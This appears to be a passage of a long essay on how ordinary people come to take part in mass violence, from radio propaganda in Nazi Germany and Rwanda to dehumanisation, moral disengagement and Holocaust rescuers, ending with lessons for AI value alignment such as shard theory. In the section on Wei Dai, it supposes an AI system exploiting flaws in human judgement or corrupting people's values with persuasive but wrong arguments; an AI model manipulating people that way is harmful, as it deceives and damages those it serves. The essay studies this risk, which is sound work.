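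Transmitters were not placed at random, so districts with good reception could have differed in other ways. Adena and colleagues found no sign that reception was related to political outcomes before radio carried politics. The outcomes themselves are harder to interpret, because a vote for the Nazis in 1933 was not a vote for genocide, and the number of deportations depended on the police as well as on informers.

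Only one of the two German studies finds that radio mattered, but they examined different groups and outcomes. Voigtländer and Voth looked at lasting attitudes among people who were children at the time, all of whom got the same message at school. Adena and colleagues looked mainly at what adults did within months or years of the broadcasts. Both studies found that the message worked best on people whose surroundings had prepared them for it.

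In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM called on Hutu to kill Tutsi during the genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used a natural experiment, comparing villages that received the signal with nearby villages where hills blocked it. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, and attributed about 10% of it, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, as violence seems to have spread from villages with good reception to their neighbours.

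Straus had doubted that radio was so important. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he argued that RTLM's reach was limited, that killing had begun in many places before its most inflammatory broadcasts, and that perpetrators usually said someone had recruited them in person. He allowed that the station had some effect, especially in coordinating local leaders and making the violence seem official. The two disagree less than it seems, because even on Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate about 90% of the participation would have happened without RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott's absolute figure also needs caution, because it implies around half a million perpetrators, more than twice Straus's estimate, and because prosecutions after a genocide will include some false accusations and miss some of the guilty.

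The Rwandan study cannot separate persuasion from coordination as clearly as the German one. A man might join in because he came to believe from the radio that Tutsi were dangerous, or because he learned from it that the authorities were behind the killing and that others would join too.

### Violence as a moral duty

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai go further than any of these researchers. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they argue that most violence, from beating a child to waging war, is morally motivated. By this they mean that the people who commit it usually feel they ought to, and would feel ashamed if they didn't. They don't claim that the violence is right.

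On their theory, people use violence to create or protect the relationships they think they should have with others. They may attack outsiders to keep their group united, or beat a subordinate to uphold a hierarchy. People in a feud follow a rule of equality, a death for a death. Sometimes people judge by proportion and accept killing in exchange for a greater benefit, as wartime leaders do when they bomb a city to shorten a war. A father who kills his daughter for the family's honour may love her and grieve for her, and still believe his community is right to demand the killing.

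The obvious objection is that people who have done something terrible have a strong motive to describe it as a duty. A man who killed his neighbour and took his cattle would rather remember defending his country. If he came up with the moral reason after the killing, it is evidence of how he protects his self-respect, but little evidence of why he killed.

It is sometimes possible to tell a sincere moral motive from an excuse. A sincere motive should appear before the act and persist when the act brings no profit. Leader Maynard notes that most of the people he quotes from Myanmar had little personal stake in the region where the Rohingya lived, and seemed to start fearing Muslims only after propaganda and news of violence reached them. Their fear is hard to explain as an excuse for greed. Testimony is also stronger evidence when it could harm the witness, as the German policeman's admission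 of what he had believed about Jews could have done.

Józefów is harder for Fiske and Rai to explain. Few of the policemen there said they had felt morally obliged to shoot, and many remembered feeling revolted and afraid of looking weak. Fiske and Rai could reply that loyalty to comrades is itself a moral motive. But if loyalty, obedience and fear of shame all count as moral motives, then almost every social motive does, and the claim that most violence is morally motivated becomes much less surprising. More plausibly, moral conviction drives some killers and makes killing seem permissible to many others, which is close to Leader Maynard's view of ideology.

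Even this weaker claim implies that stronger moral motivation can make people behave worse, because it makes them more willing to sacrifice for what they think is right, whether or not they are correct. If the Helmbrechts guards thought they were doing their duty when they ignored the order to stop killing, a stronger sense of duty would have made them worse.

Benevolence differs from moral motivation, but false beliefs can misdirect it too. The woman in Myanmar wanted to protect people she cared about, and caring about them more would not have corrected her beliefs about Muslims. Making people indifferent to morality would not solve this, because refusing to kill or hiding a fugitive can also take strong conviction. But an engineer who strengthened an artificial agent's commitment to doing right, without improving its judgement of who is dangerous, who is guilty and what alternatives remain,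 could make it more determined but no safer.

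## How victims are left out of moral concern

An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests it counts. False beliefs about who is dangerous can lead someone to support violence, but a person who gave the victims' interests full weight would still look hard for another way to be safe. To take part in the violence, a person must somehow leave the victims out of their moral circle.

Concern comes in degrees, so a circle with a sharp edge is a simplification. Suppose a person assigns a weight *wᵢ* to the welfare *uᵢ* of each being, and her concern for others is the sum of the products *wᵢuᵢ*. Someone outside her circle has a weight of zero, a distant stranger may have a small positive weight, and an enemy may have a negative weight, so she is glad when he suffers. The eight-year-olds who shared more readily with classmates than with other children were already giving more weight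 to their classmates' welfare.

People can harm others in at least three ways while still believing that harming others is wrong. A landlord who evicts a family in midwinter may think that people like them don't matter. He may accept that they matter but tell himself that the bank left him no choice. Or he may own hundreds of flats through an agent and never learn that the family existed, in which case rebutting excuses won't help them because he isn't making any.

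### Seeing victims as less than human

The psychologist Nick Haslam asked people which traits distinguish humans from other species and which are characteristic of humans, and inferred from their answers that dehumanisation takes two forms. Animalistic dehumanisation denies people traits such as rationality, civility and moral sensibility, as when colonists call a conquered people savages. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies them warmth, emotion and agency, as when a manager treats workers as interchangeable parts.

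The usual theory is that people hesitate to hurt other humans and that dehumanisation weakens this inhibition. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that this is true only of harm done for gain, because someone who wants to punish needs a victim who can deserve the punishment, feel it and understand it. In one of their experiments, 363 Americans imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some were told that they would get $2 million for it, and others that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The description either called him just "a man" or gave his name, age and personality.

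Participants rated their willingness to harm a man from 1 to 7. When the motive was money, the average was 4.64 if he was described only as a man and 3.90 if he was described as a person called John. When the motive was punishment, the averages were 4.04 and 4.13, which is no detectable difference. But the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086), and leaving out a man's name is a mild way to dehumanise him. A survey about drone strikes gave similar results. The less capacity for thought and feeling people saw in Iraqi civilians, the more they approved of strikes that killed civilians (r = −0.34), but the capacity they saw in ISIS terrorists did not reliably predict approval of strikes that killed terrorists.

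Moral anger and dehumanisation can still go together. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013), people who felt more anger and disgust towards criminals also dehumanised them more. Rai and colleagues have criticised measures of dehumanisation like this one because they count unflattering traits such as coldness, and so may partly reflect dislike.

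In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), the psychologist Harriet Over doubts that perpetrators commonly see their victims as less than human. Nazi writers called Jews parasites, but often in the same text they also called them swindlers, traitors and plotters, terms that apply only to humans. Perpetrators also humiliate victims or kill them in public to warn others, which would make no sense if they saw the victims as animals. Over adds that people cherish babies and pets, who lack most of the traits on Haslam's lists. She suspects that if Haslam had asked how humans differ from angels, people would have listed greed and spite, which hostile groups readily see in one another. In her view, animal insults work mainly by making a group seem disgusting, threatening or low in status.

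Haslam and two colleagues replied that Over had attacked a straw man. The best evidence against her comes from *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025), which combined existing data on 128,022 people. Those who rated a group as less human were more supportive of violence against it, even after adjustment for how much they disliked it. New surveys in several countries, including Russia, Ukraine and Israel during their wars, gave the same result. Of 1,180 respondents who gave a group a low rating for humanity, 59% said they meant it literally, but the answer they chose was that the group was "in some sense" truly less than human, which could still be a moral judgement. The surveys also measured support for violence rather than violent acts.

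Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, counted words about mental states in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In passages about Jews, words for feelings and sensations became rarer in the years before July 1941, which the team treats as the start of systematic mass murder. Words for planning and intention showed no clear trend before that date but became more common after it. Passages about other subjects did not show this pattern.

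The trends were small, and only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse. Most of the missing months came before the killing began. Within those limits, the results fit both sides of the debate. Propagandists may first have made Jewish suffering easier to ignore, then portrayed Jews as cunning enemies to justify killing that was already under way. Rai and colleagues similarly suggest that comparing Jews to rats did more to make the German public indifferent to Jews than to make Nazi officials hate them. Teaching people that outsiders have minds might therefore reduce indifference, but it would not protect a group they believe is plotting against them.

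### Excusing the act

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people exempt their own harmful acts from their own moral standards. He thought that people normally behave well partly because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't, and he described eight ways of avoiding that self-condemnation:

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | Lynch mobs in the American South claimed to be bringing the guilty to justice. |
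| Euphemistic labelling | Nazi officials wrote "special treatment" when they meant killing. |
| Advantageous comparison | Defenders of American slavery said that factory workers in the North lived worse than slaves. |
| Displacement of responsibility | Eichmann told the court in Jerusalem that he had only followed orders. |
| Diffusion of responsibility | One official lists the deportees, another schedules the train and a third guards the platform, and none of them feels like a killer. |
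| Ignoring or distorting consequences | A bomber crew sees fires on the ground but not the people in them. |
| Dehumanisation | Rwandan propagandists called Tutsi cockroaches. |
| Attribution of blame | A violent husband says that his wife provoked him. |

Moral justification fits the theory least well, because a man who sincerely believes that a lynching is just is acting on his moral standards, not switching them off.

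If people think of these excuses only after doing harm, removing the excuses would not have prevented it. Eichmann's plea looks like an excuse of this kind, since he had boasted of his zeal when he thought he was among friends. But some of these mechanisms can operate before the harm. In an experiment that Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975, participants gave stronger electric shocks to people they had heard described as an "animalistic, rotten bunch". As Landry and colleagues note, though, the description probably also made participants dislike the group, and that may have been the real cause. The best evidence that feeling less responsible can come before harm is the version of Milgram's experiment in which somebody else pressed the switches and almost every participant continued.

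Rai and colleagues found that dehumanisation can be a result of harm as well as a cause, even when the harm is only imagined. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 rated his capacity for thought and feeling at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among people who had not imagined hurting him. They had been told nothing bad about the man. Seeing him as less of a person could in turn make it easier to harm him in reality. Many of Bandura's mechanisms probably both lead people to cause harm and help them excuse it afterwards.

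### Harms that whole societies accepted

People may not need an excuse for taking part in a harmful practice if nobody around them treats it as harmful. Slavery lasted for centuries in societies whose members thought of themselves as decent, and some slaveholders had a reputation for kindness.

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, explained in his *Narrative* of 1845 how slaveholders could remain ignorant of the suffering around them. A slave owned by a planter called Colonel Lloyd met Lloyd on the road without recognising him and, when Lloyd asked about his master, said that he treated him badly. A few weeks later, Lloyd sold him to a Georgia trader. Slaves therefore learned to tell anyone who asked that they were content. A slaveholder who believed he was kind could hear this belief confirmed by the people he was harming, because they had good reason to fear telling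 him the truth.

Ignorance does not fully explain why slaveholders left enslaved people out of their moral concern. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing but kept hundreds of people enslaved. Frederick Douglass described a mistress, Sophia Auld, who at first treated him warmly and taught him to read. Her husband told her that educating a slave was unsafe, and she eventually opposed Douglass's reading more fiercely than her husband did. Her early kindness seems to have been real, but it did not last once she learned what slavery required of her.

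Some philosophers think industrial animal farming is a present-day example of victims being left out of moral concern. The harm is done for gain, since few people who buy pork hate pigs, and most buyers never see the farm. Rai and colleagues' theory implies that noticing animals' feelings should reduce support for such farming. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* (2023) reports some experimental support for this, though the effects were weak.

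The comparison with slavery is controversial. Its defenders argue that suffering matters whoever feels it and that a pig's inability to reason does not make its pain less bad. Critics reply that humans have a special moral status, or that killing an animal is not wrong if it has had a decent life. Critics who give the first reply would have to show that this status permits causing animals severe suffering for cheaper food, not just that human interests come first when they conflict with those of animals. The second reply defends only farms that give animals a decent life, so it does little to justify keeping sows in crates too narrow to turn round in.

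### Williams's argument that we are probably making such a mistake

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that Western societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious, happens on a large scale and involves many members of society. His first argument reasons from history:

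1. A society can do grave wrong while sincerely believing that it is acting well.
2. Almost every other society has done so.
3. We are in much the same position to judge our own values as they were.

Therefore we are probably doing so too.

The first premise assumes that some moral claims are true whatever a society believes. Williams defends it with the example of a sincere Nazi, whose life he thinks was a moral disaster even if his error was innocent. He supports the second with the examples of slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the oppression of women, though he admits he is not a historian. His example for the third is the Romans, who congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and owned slaves. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up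 when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

Williams's second argument combines small doubts about many moral questions. A society can be wrong about who matters, what is good for them, how harshly to punish, or how much it owes to the poor and to future generations. On abortion, it could err in either direction. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has permitted about a million grave wrongs a year. If they don't, its culture may be pressing many women into life-changing burdens for no good reason. Suppose there are 15 such questions, and we are 95% confident on each that our practice is not catastrophically wrong. If the questions are independent, the chance that we avoid catastrophe on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so at least one catastrophe is more likely than not.

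This conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. With 99% confidence on each question, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 14%. The errors may also share a cause, and if the 15 answers were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be 5% on Williams's own figures. He replies that a full list would be much longer and that many errors exclude each other, such as punishing too harshly and too leniently, which raises the total. The calculation shows why confidence in each answer doesn't justify confidence in all of them together, but it can't establish that a catastrophe is probable.

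The historical argument doesn't depend on these figures, and the best objection to it concerns the third premise. Modern democracies have ways of finding their mistakes that Rome lacked. Most adults can vote, sue and publish complaints, and we know about earlier blind spots. These safeguards make a repetition of slavery less likely. They give much less protection to animals, future generations and poor people abroad, who cannot vote in the countries whose choices affect them. Many of Williams's possible catastrophes involve these groups.

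### What the widening of moral circles supports

Optimists reply that moral circles have widened over time. The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky described concern spreading from the family to the nation, then to all humanity and finally to animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer developed the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Abolition, votes for women and laws against cruelty to animals fit this pattern. If the widening continues, ordinary value formation may correct its own mistakes.

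This evidence is somewhat circular, because we measure progress by our present values. Any society that did the same would find that history had progressed toward its own values. The objection is weaker for slavery, because the people the law excluded could say for themselves that they were wronged.

The trend toward wider moral concern has also reversed. Jews gained legal equality throughout the German Empire in 1871, and within one lifetime the German state had stripped them of citizenship and set out to murder them all. Wider sympathies also don't always change practice. Laws against animal cruelty spread during the same two centuries in which the number of animals people raise and kill for food grew enormously.

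Past progress even supports Williams's second premise, since each extension of moral concern exposed an earlier mistake that most people had missed or tolerated. It shows that societies can correct such mistakes over generations, but not that a person who grows up in the ordinary way will recognize those of her own time. Correcting them usually took dissenters and resistance by the victims, and sometimes force. The United States abolished slavery only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

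They also needed institutions that could still change. As Williams recounts, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in 1861 to stop the southern states from seceding. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject, but too few states ratified it. If it had taken effect, an earlier generation would have left Americans who later came to see slavery as wrong with no legal means of ending it nationally.

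## Whether sympathy, principle or reflection restrains people

Some people refused to take part in the wrongs of their time. A few of the policemen at Józefów would not shoot, and some people across occupied Europe risked their lives to hide Jews. A designer who wanted to borrow only the good parts of human morality would need to know whether these people were moved by sympathy for the victims, a principle they held, or reflection on what others had taught them.

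### Huck Finn, Himmler and Edwards

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) uses three people to show how sympathy and principle can conflict. He uses "sympathy" for any fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to bring him misfortune, as distinct from a judgement about what one ought to do. A "bad morality" is a set of principles that someone sincerely accepts but that Bennett deeply disapproves of, as he trusts his readers do.

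In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him, because Jim's owner has never done him any harm and he thinks he is helping to rob her. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in and feels relieved, until Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Two slave hunters then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour betraying Jim, and that he has only a feeling on the other side. Huck thinks he has been weak and wicked to act on that feeling.

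Bennett's example of the opposite outcome is Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In a 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for having seen hundreds of corpses and still "remained decent fellows". Bennett takes this to mean that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims but overrode it because he thought duty required their deaths. Bennett also cites Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions, which Himmler's physician attributed to a divided mind.

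The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have felt no conflict. He taught that everyone deserves eternal torment, and that the saints in heaven will rejoice when they see the damned suffer. Edwards never tortured anyone, but Bennett considers his morality worse than Himmler's and suspects that ordinary sympathy played little part in his life.

Huck comes close to simply following his feelings when he gives up on morality and resolves to do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks this is a mistake, because sympathy comes and goes, and principles can carry a person through spells of anger, meanness or depression. He advises keeping one's principles but revising them when their results become unbearable. The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but after watching men die he called it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet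 and fitting.

People should sometimes act against their sympathy, however. A mother may be right to hand her screaming child to a doctor, and Bennett thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War despite horrors that might have made a soldier a pacifist. He gives no rule for telling these cases from Himmler's. An Allied soldier and an SS man who suppress their pity are doing the same thing psychologically. The difference is whether their principles are correct, which someone with bad principles can't see from his own point of view.

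### What Huck was responding to

Himmler is a poor example of sympathy overridden by principle. The philosopher Richard Holton notes in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that in the same speech Himmler told his men to be decent to people of their own blood "and to no one else", and called it a crime against that blood to worry about the victims. His stomach pains are weak evidence of sympathy, since he had discussed them with his fiancée in 1928, long before he murdered anyone. On this evidence, Himmler had little sympathy for his principles to overcome, which makes him more like Edwards than Huck. Major Trapp, who wept as he passed on the order at Józefów, is a better example of suppressed sympathy, although he seems to have acted out of obedience more than conviction.

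Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, objects to Bennett's account of Huck because she thinks his reluctance to betray Jim is more than a blind feeling. On the raft, Huck constantly takes in evidence that Jim is a person like himself, and at one point he surprises himself by apologising to him. He never draws the conclusion, but the evidence affects what he can bring himself to do. On her reading he is "a good boy with imperfect knowledge", who responds, without knowing it, to the fact that makes betraying Jim wrong.

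Arpaly contrasts Huck with an imaginary extremist called Ron, who believes that killing is wrong only if the victim is Jewish. Ron wants to kill a woman called Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish. He acts rightly and on principle, but his reason has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong, and he would feel free to kill her gentile neighbour. James Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck did not believe he should help Jim. Taylor (2012) defends Huck against this objection in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*. A designer has more reason to care whether Huck would act well again than whether he deserves praise. If Arpaly is right, Huck's concern should extend to other enslaved people as he gets to know them.

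Huck's sympathy for Jim does not reliably restrain him in the novel. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, describes the closing chapters, where Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer leave Jim locked in a cabin for three weeks to stage an elaborate escape. They hide a piece of brass in his food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats that bite him. Huck shows no concern. Earlier, when Jim hoped to steal his children out of slavery, Huck felt sorry for the man who owned them but not for the children. When Jim gives up his chance of freedom to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside", which makes an exception for Jim and leaves Huck's prejudice intact.

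Clarke traces these failures to Huck's decision to stop thinking about right and wrong. Huck knew that abolitionists existed and that slavery was illegal across the river, but he never asked whether the abolitionists might be right. Clarke concludes that sympathy can't reliably correct bad principles because the principles shape the sympathy. He is right that kindness to one person need not extend to that person's group. In the Rwandan genocide, Hutu killers were as likely as other Hutu to have Tutsi friends or relatives.

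*Huckleberry Finn* is a novel, so it is weak evidence about how real people behave. Many critics also read its last chapters as an allegory of how the United States treated former slaves after the Civil War, so Holton mostly leaves them aside. He also cites Twain's memory of seeing a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore for doing something awkwardly. Twain was ten. He believed the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed "somehow wrong", and he could not have explained why. Nobody in the village approved, but hardly anyone said so.

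Holton thinks Huck was in a similar state, torn between two moral views and not convinced of either. In a version Twain wrote for public readings, Huck says he couldn't tell whether he was doing right or wrong. In Holton's view, sympathy inclines people towards moral beliefs much as seeing something inclines them to believe it is there, so few people act on sympathy while remaining sure that they are doing wrong. If so, sympathy gives people moral knowledge as well as restraining them. But people also adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done, as the men of Battalion 101 did, and in such cases their beliefs move away from what sympathy supports.

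### How sympathy can lead to harm

Clarke also cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who worked on the original helper-and-hinderer experiment with babies. In *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom argues that feeling what other people feel is a bad guide to helping them. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person at a time, usually someone familiar or appealing, and neglects everyone else.

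Sympathy for one person can come at the expense of others. In one experiment, Daniel Batson and his colleagues told participants about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Participants could move her ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. About three-quarters of those who had imagined how she felt moved her up, compared with about a third of those who had tried to stay objective.

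Such partiality can also make an agent willing to harm outsiders. Suppose an act would benefit a friend by 1 and harm a stranger by 10. Someone who gives the friend's welfare a weight of 0.4 and the stranger's a weight of 0.05 will refuse, because the weighted benefit, 0.4, is less than the weighted harm, 0.5. If her concern for the friend grows to a weight of 1 and her concern for the stranger stays the same, she will do it, even though she has become more caring overall. Stories about suffering can have this effect on whole populations when they blame the suffering on an enemy. The woman in Myanmar who feared for "our Buddhists" had plenty of sympathy, and Fiske and Rai would expect violence on behalf of such victims to feel like a duty.

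Bloom prefers compassion, by which he means caring about people without sharing their feelings, and wants reasoning to direct it. Bennett's "sympathy" is broad enough to include much of this, so the two disagree less than the title of Bloom's book suggests. Bloom's experiments can't show whether compassion of this kind would move anyone to take a serious risk.

### People who hid Jews

For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust and 126 who had lived under the same Nazi occupation but had not. The rescuers more often described close families and parents who had reasoned with them instead of hitting them. They were also more likely to say they had learned to care about all kinds of people. This pattern fits Hoffman's account of how children develop concern for others.

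The Oliners also classified what first moved the rescuers to act. About 37% responded mainly to the distress of the person in front of them, and about 11% acted on their own principles, such as justice. The largest group, about 52%, acted because a community they belonged to, such as a church or resistance network, expected it of them.

These figures give some support to both Bennett and Bloom, but they are hardest to reconcile with the idea that a single restraint inside the individual holds people back. Many rescuers did what their group considered right, and their group happened to be good. The same readiness to meet a group's expectations kept men shooting at Józefów.

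Rescuers seem to have deliberated little when they decided to help. Echoes & Reflections' *Those Who Dared to Rescue* (2021), a handout for schools, describes them as people who "did not overthink their choices". But the handout is a generalisation, and rescuers were usually recalling events from decades earlier. People can also act quickly after years of reflection, and someone who hid a family for two years had time to reconsider.

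But character alone was not enough. Varese and Yaish (2000), in *The Importance of Being Asked*, reanalysed the Oliners' data and found that a direct request made rescue much more likely. According to their working paper, a willing person might not know how to start, and helping the wrong stranger could be very dangerous. A request from an acquaintance, or from someone a trusted go-between had sent, solved both problems.

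Varese and Yaish also found that few people refused a request. This doesn't mean that most Europeans would have helped if asked, because fugitives chose carefully whom to approach. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 were willing to hide a fugitive, and fugitives asked 90 of them and 9 of the others. Then 91% of requests would succeed, although only 10% of the town was willing. The Oliners' sample also contained about three rescuers for every non-rescuer, whereas rescuers were a tiny minority of the population, so its success rate can't be applied to Europe as a whole.

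McDoom's work on Rwanda suggests that being asked mattered for killing too. Many people were probably never asked to do either, so we can't tell from their lives what sympathy or principle would have made them do.

### Values outside the conditions that formed them

Machine-learning systems often fail when conditions change or when someone designs an input to fool them. In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, wrote that he saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He suspected that people behave sensibly only within a small range of situations, and that nobody knows exactly where that range ends.

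He thinks that even an AI system that was trying to help could push people outside this range. It might give them power faster than they could develop morally, or invent pleasures far more addictive than video games. While searching for what people like most, it might find options that exploit flaws in their judgement, or moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. A system trying to corrupt people's values would have an easier task than one defending them, because it would only have to check whether its target had been persuaded, while the defender would have to tell manipulation from useful information.

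Other researchers objected that people can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is strange and slow down, and that human reasoning has coped well with conditions far from those in which it evolved. Dai agreed that patient discussion might eventually reach the right answers, but expected many mistakes on the way. Another objection was that a person's values are themselves the standard, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to fail. One answer is that people sometimes repudiate what they did once life returns to normal, though this doesn't apply to Eichmann, who regretted only that he had not finished.

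The history of mass killing supports Dai's general point, since the men of Battalion 101 had behaved acceptably in Hamburg before they took part in it. But it doesn't show that people always fail in extreme conditions, because the rescuers faced them too.

Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safeguards. A commenter replied that he had it backwards, because reflection leads people in all directions and instinct is the safety check. A grand theory may imply that killing a class of people will bring a golden age, the commenter argued, but people feel in their gut that killing so many is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings are also the product of a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game that had accidentally evolved seemingly conscious creatures. Instinct gives a player little guidance on whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, or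 whether saving a copy first makes a difference.

Each of them can cite historical evidence. To carry out a theory like the commenter's, Soviet officials had to tell party members to ignore their humane feelings. But most white people in Twain's boyhood town felt that slavery was acceptable, and it took abolitionists' arguments, among other things, to change such minds.

Dai later suggested using intuition and reasoning to check each other. This is close to Bennett's advice, and more promising than keeping one and discarding the other. How well it works depends on whether they fail independently. If each goes wrong in 10% of hard cases, both would go wrong together in only 1% if their failures were independent, but could do so in as many as 10% if the same cause corrupted both. Nazi schools taught children to find Jews repellent and also taught them a theory that justified the feeling, so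 a child who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed. Dai gave Nazism and cults as examples of people successfully exploiting flaws in other people's values.

*Morality is Scary*, a later essay by Dai, suggests a possible common cause. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, Dai argues that competition for status within a group shapes most people's moral beliefs. He thinks only a small minority are eager to find and correct their moral errors, although many alignment researchers picture people in general this way. For everyone else, reflection may mostly produce better arguments for whatever the group already admires, which would make it risky to build an AI around the values people would hold after thinking for longer.

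Competition for status explains some of the conduct at Józefów, where men shot people partly to avoid being called weak. It explains the rescuers' conduct less well. Most had to hide what they were doing from their neighbours, so they could expect little admiration at the time, and those who lived among anti-Semites could expect contempt if they were discovered. Some were loyal to a church or a resistance group whose respect they valued, but a person who sheltered a stranger in secret without such a group was not competing for anyone's approval.

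## Learning from how people acquire values: shard theory

The people who hid Jews were a small minority, but something in their brains and histories made them willing to take the risk. Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think anyone who wants to give machines good values should start by finding out what makes such people care. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of online essays, is the best-known modern statement of this idea.

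### What Turner and Pope claim

Turner and Pope claim that some people care about others, and some even care about animals much weaker than themselves. Because the cause of this care already exists, researchers can study it. Turner and Pope do not say that the typical person is kind enough to trust with great power, and Turner rejects the inference that a superhuman machine will probably turn out well because people and dogs mostly have.

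Turner illustrates the point with an alien who arrives with a few billion computers made of protein, which stand for human beings. Some of the computers have human values, but the alien has forgotten how its people trained them and can't promise that the method works at higher levels of intelligence. Turner thinks that in that case many alignment researchers should make it their top priority to work out how the aliens did it.

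The history of massacres does not refute this claim, but the claim supports a weaker conclusion than the template argument does. It gives researchers a reason to study how people acquire values, but it does not show that what they find will be safe to build.

In a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope went further, saying that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by the same underlying process as people, as far as possible. He compared this to copying a painting by hand instead of photographing it. A photograph precisely captures everything that someone thought to measure. A painter's copy will be less exact, but may also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which nobody thought to specify. Human values probably have important features that nobody has noticed, and Pope thinks that copying the process gives the best chance of including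 them.

Copying the whole process also copies its bad features, such as spite. Turner and Pope's original proposal is easier to defend, because a designer who first finds out what each part does can choose which parts to copy.

### From a smile to a friendship

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. Most of the local wiring in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out random. The brain learns by constantly predicting what it will experience next, and it also learns from rewards. An example that CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, uses in its summary of the theory shows how a value could grow from this beginning:

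1. A child's genes give her a crude circuit that produces a reward when she sees something simple, such as a smile.
2. She tells her friend a joke, he smiles, and the circuit fires.
3. Her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to visit him and deciding to tell the joke. Researchers call this step credit assignment.
4. After many such episodes, these tendencies form a cluster that becomes active when she is with her friend or thinking about him. Turner and Pope call the cluster a shard.
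5. As she learns to plan, the shard starts to favour any plan that she expects to make him happy, including plans she has never tried.

The thoughts her brain strengthened were about her friend. She had none about her reward circuit, because she didn't know she had one. On this account, she therefore ends up wanting her friend to be happy, not merely wanting the reward. If someone offered her a drug that gave her the pleasure of seeing him smile but made her neglect him, her concern for him would be a reason to refuse it. This is also an answer to psychological egoism, since a person's own rewards can produce a desire for someone else's good.

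Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Turner and Pope use shard theory to explain this difference. They suggest that people mostly learn to help in face-to-face encounters, so their concern is strongest in similar situations. They explain Milgram's results in a similar way, suggesting that a learned tendency to obey has more influence when an authority is present. This fits the finding that obedience fell when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone.

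However, researchers knew all these facts before they had the theory, and the theory is flexible enough to fit many others. Turner accepts that people could learn a very wide range of values from different histories of reward. He also concedes that theories of inborn motives better explain why first-time mothers immediately begin caring for their young and why rats deprived of salt are drawn to signals of very salty water.

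If values depend so heavily on context, that counts against the second premise of the template argument, which says that concern for others governs what people do when it matters. The concern a child learns at home and in the playground may have little influence years later when an officer orders him to shoot strangers. A designer who relied on this mechanism would need to train concern in a huge variety of situations or find another way to make it general.

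### Why a lifetime may be better evidence than evolution

Pessimists about AI often compare its training to natural selection. Selection favoured human ancestors who reproduced, but their descendants use contraception to have sex without having children. By analogy, developers who train a machine to pursue one goal may get a machine that pursues another.

Pope thinks this is the wrong comparison, and an essay by Pope and colleagues is titled "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Natural selection shapes people's values only indirectly, by changing genes that influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each brain then develops its own values through experience. AI training is more like this learning from experience, because it repeatedly changes the connections inside a single network in response to what that network does. Developers can also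 decide during training which of the network's actions to reward, which natural selection cannot do for a growing child.

Pope also sees a similarity in how brains and language models learn: mostly by prediction, with a smaller contribution from rewards. In the interview he mentioned an Anthropic experiment that brought human preferences into pre-training instead of leaving them until the end of training. He thinks this is closer to how the brain learns, since a child receives rewards from birth.

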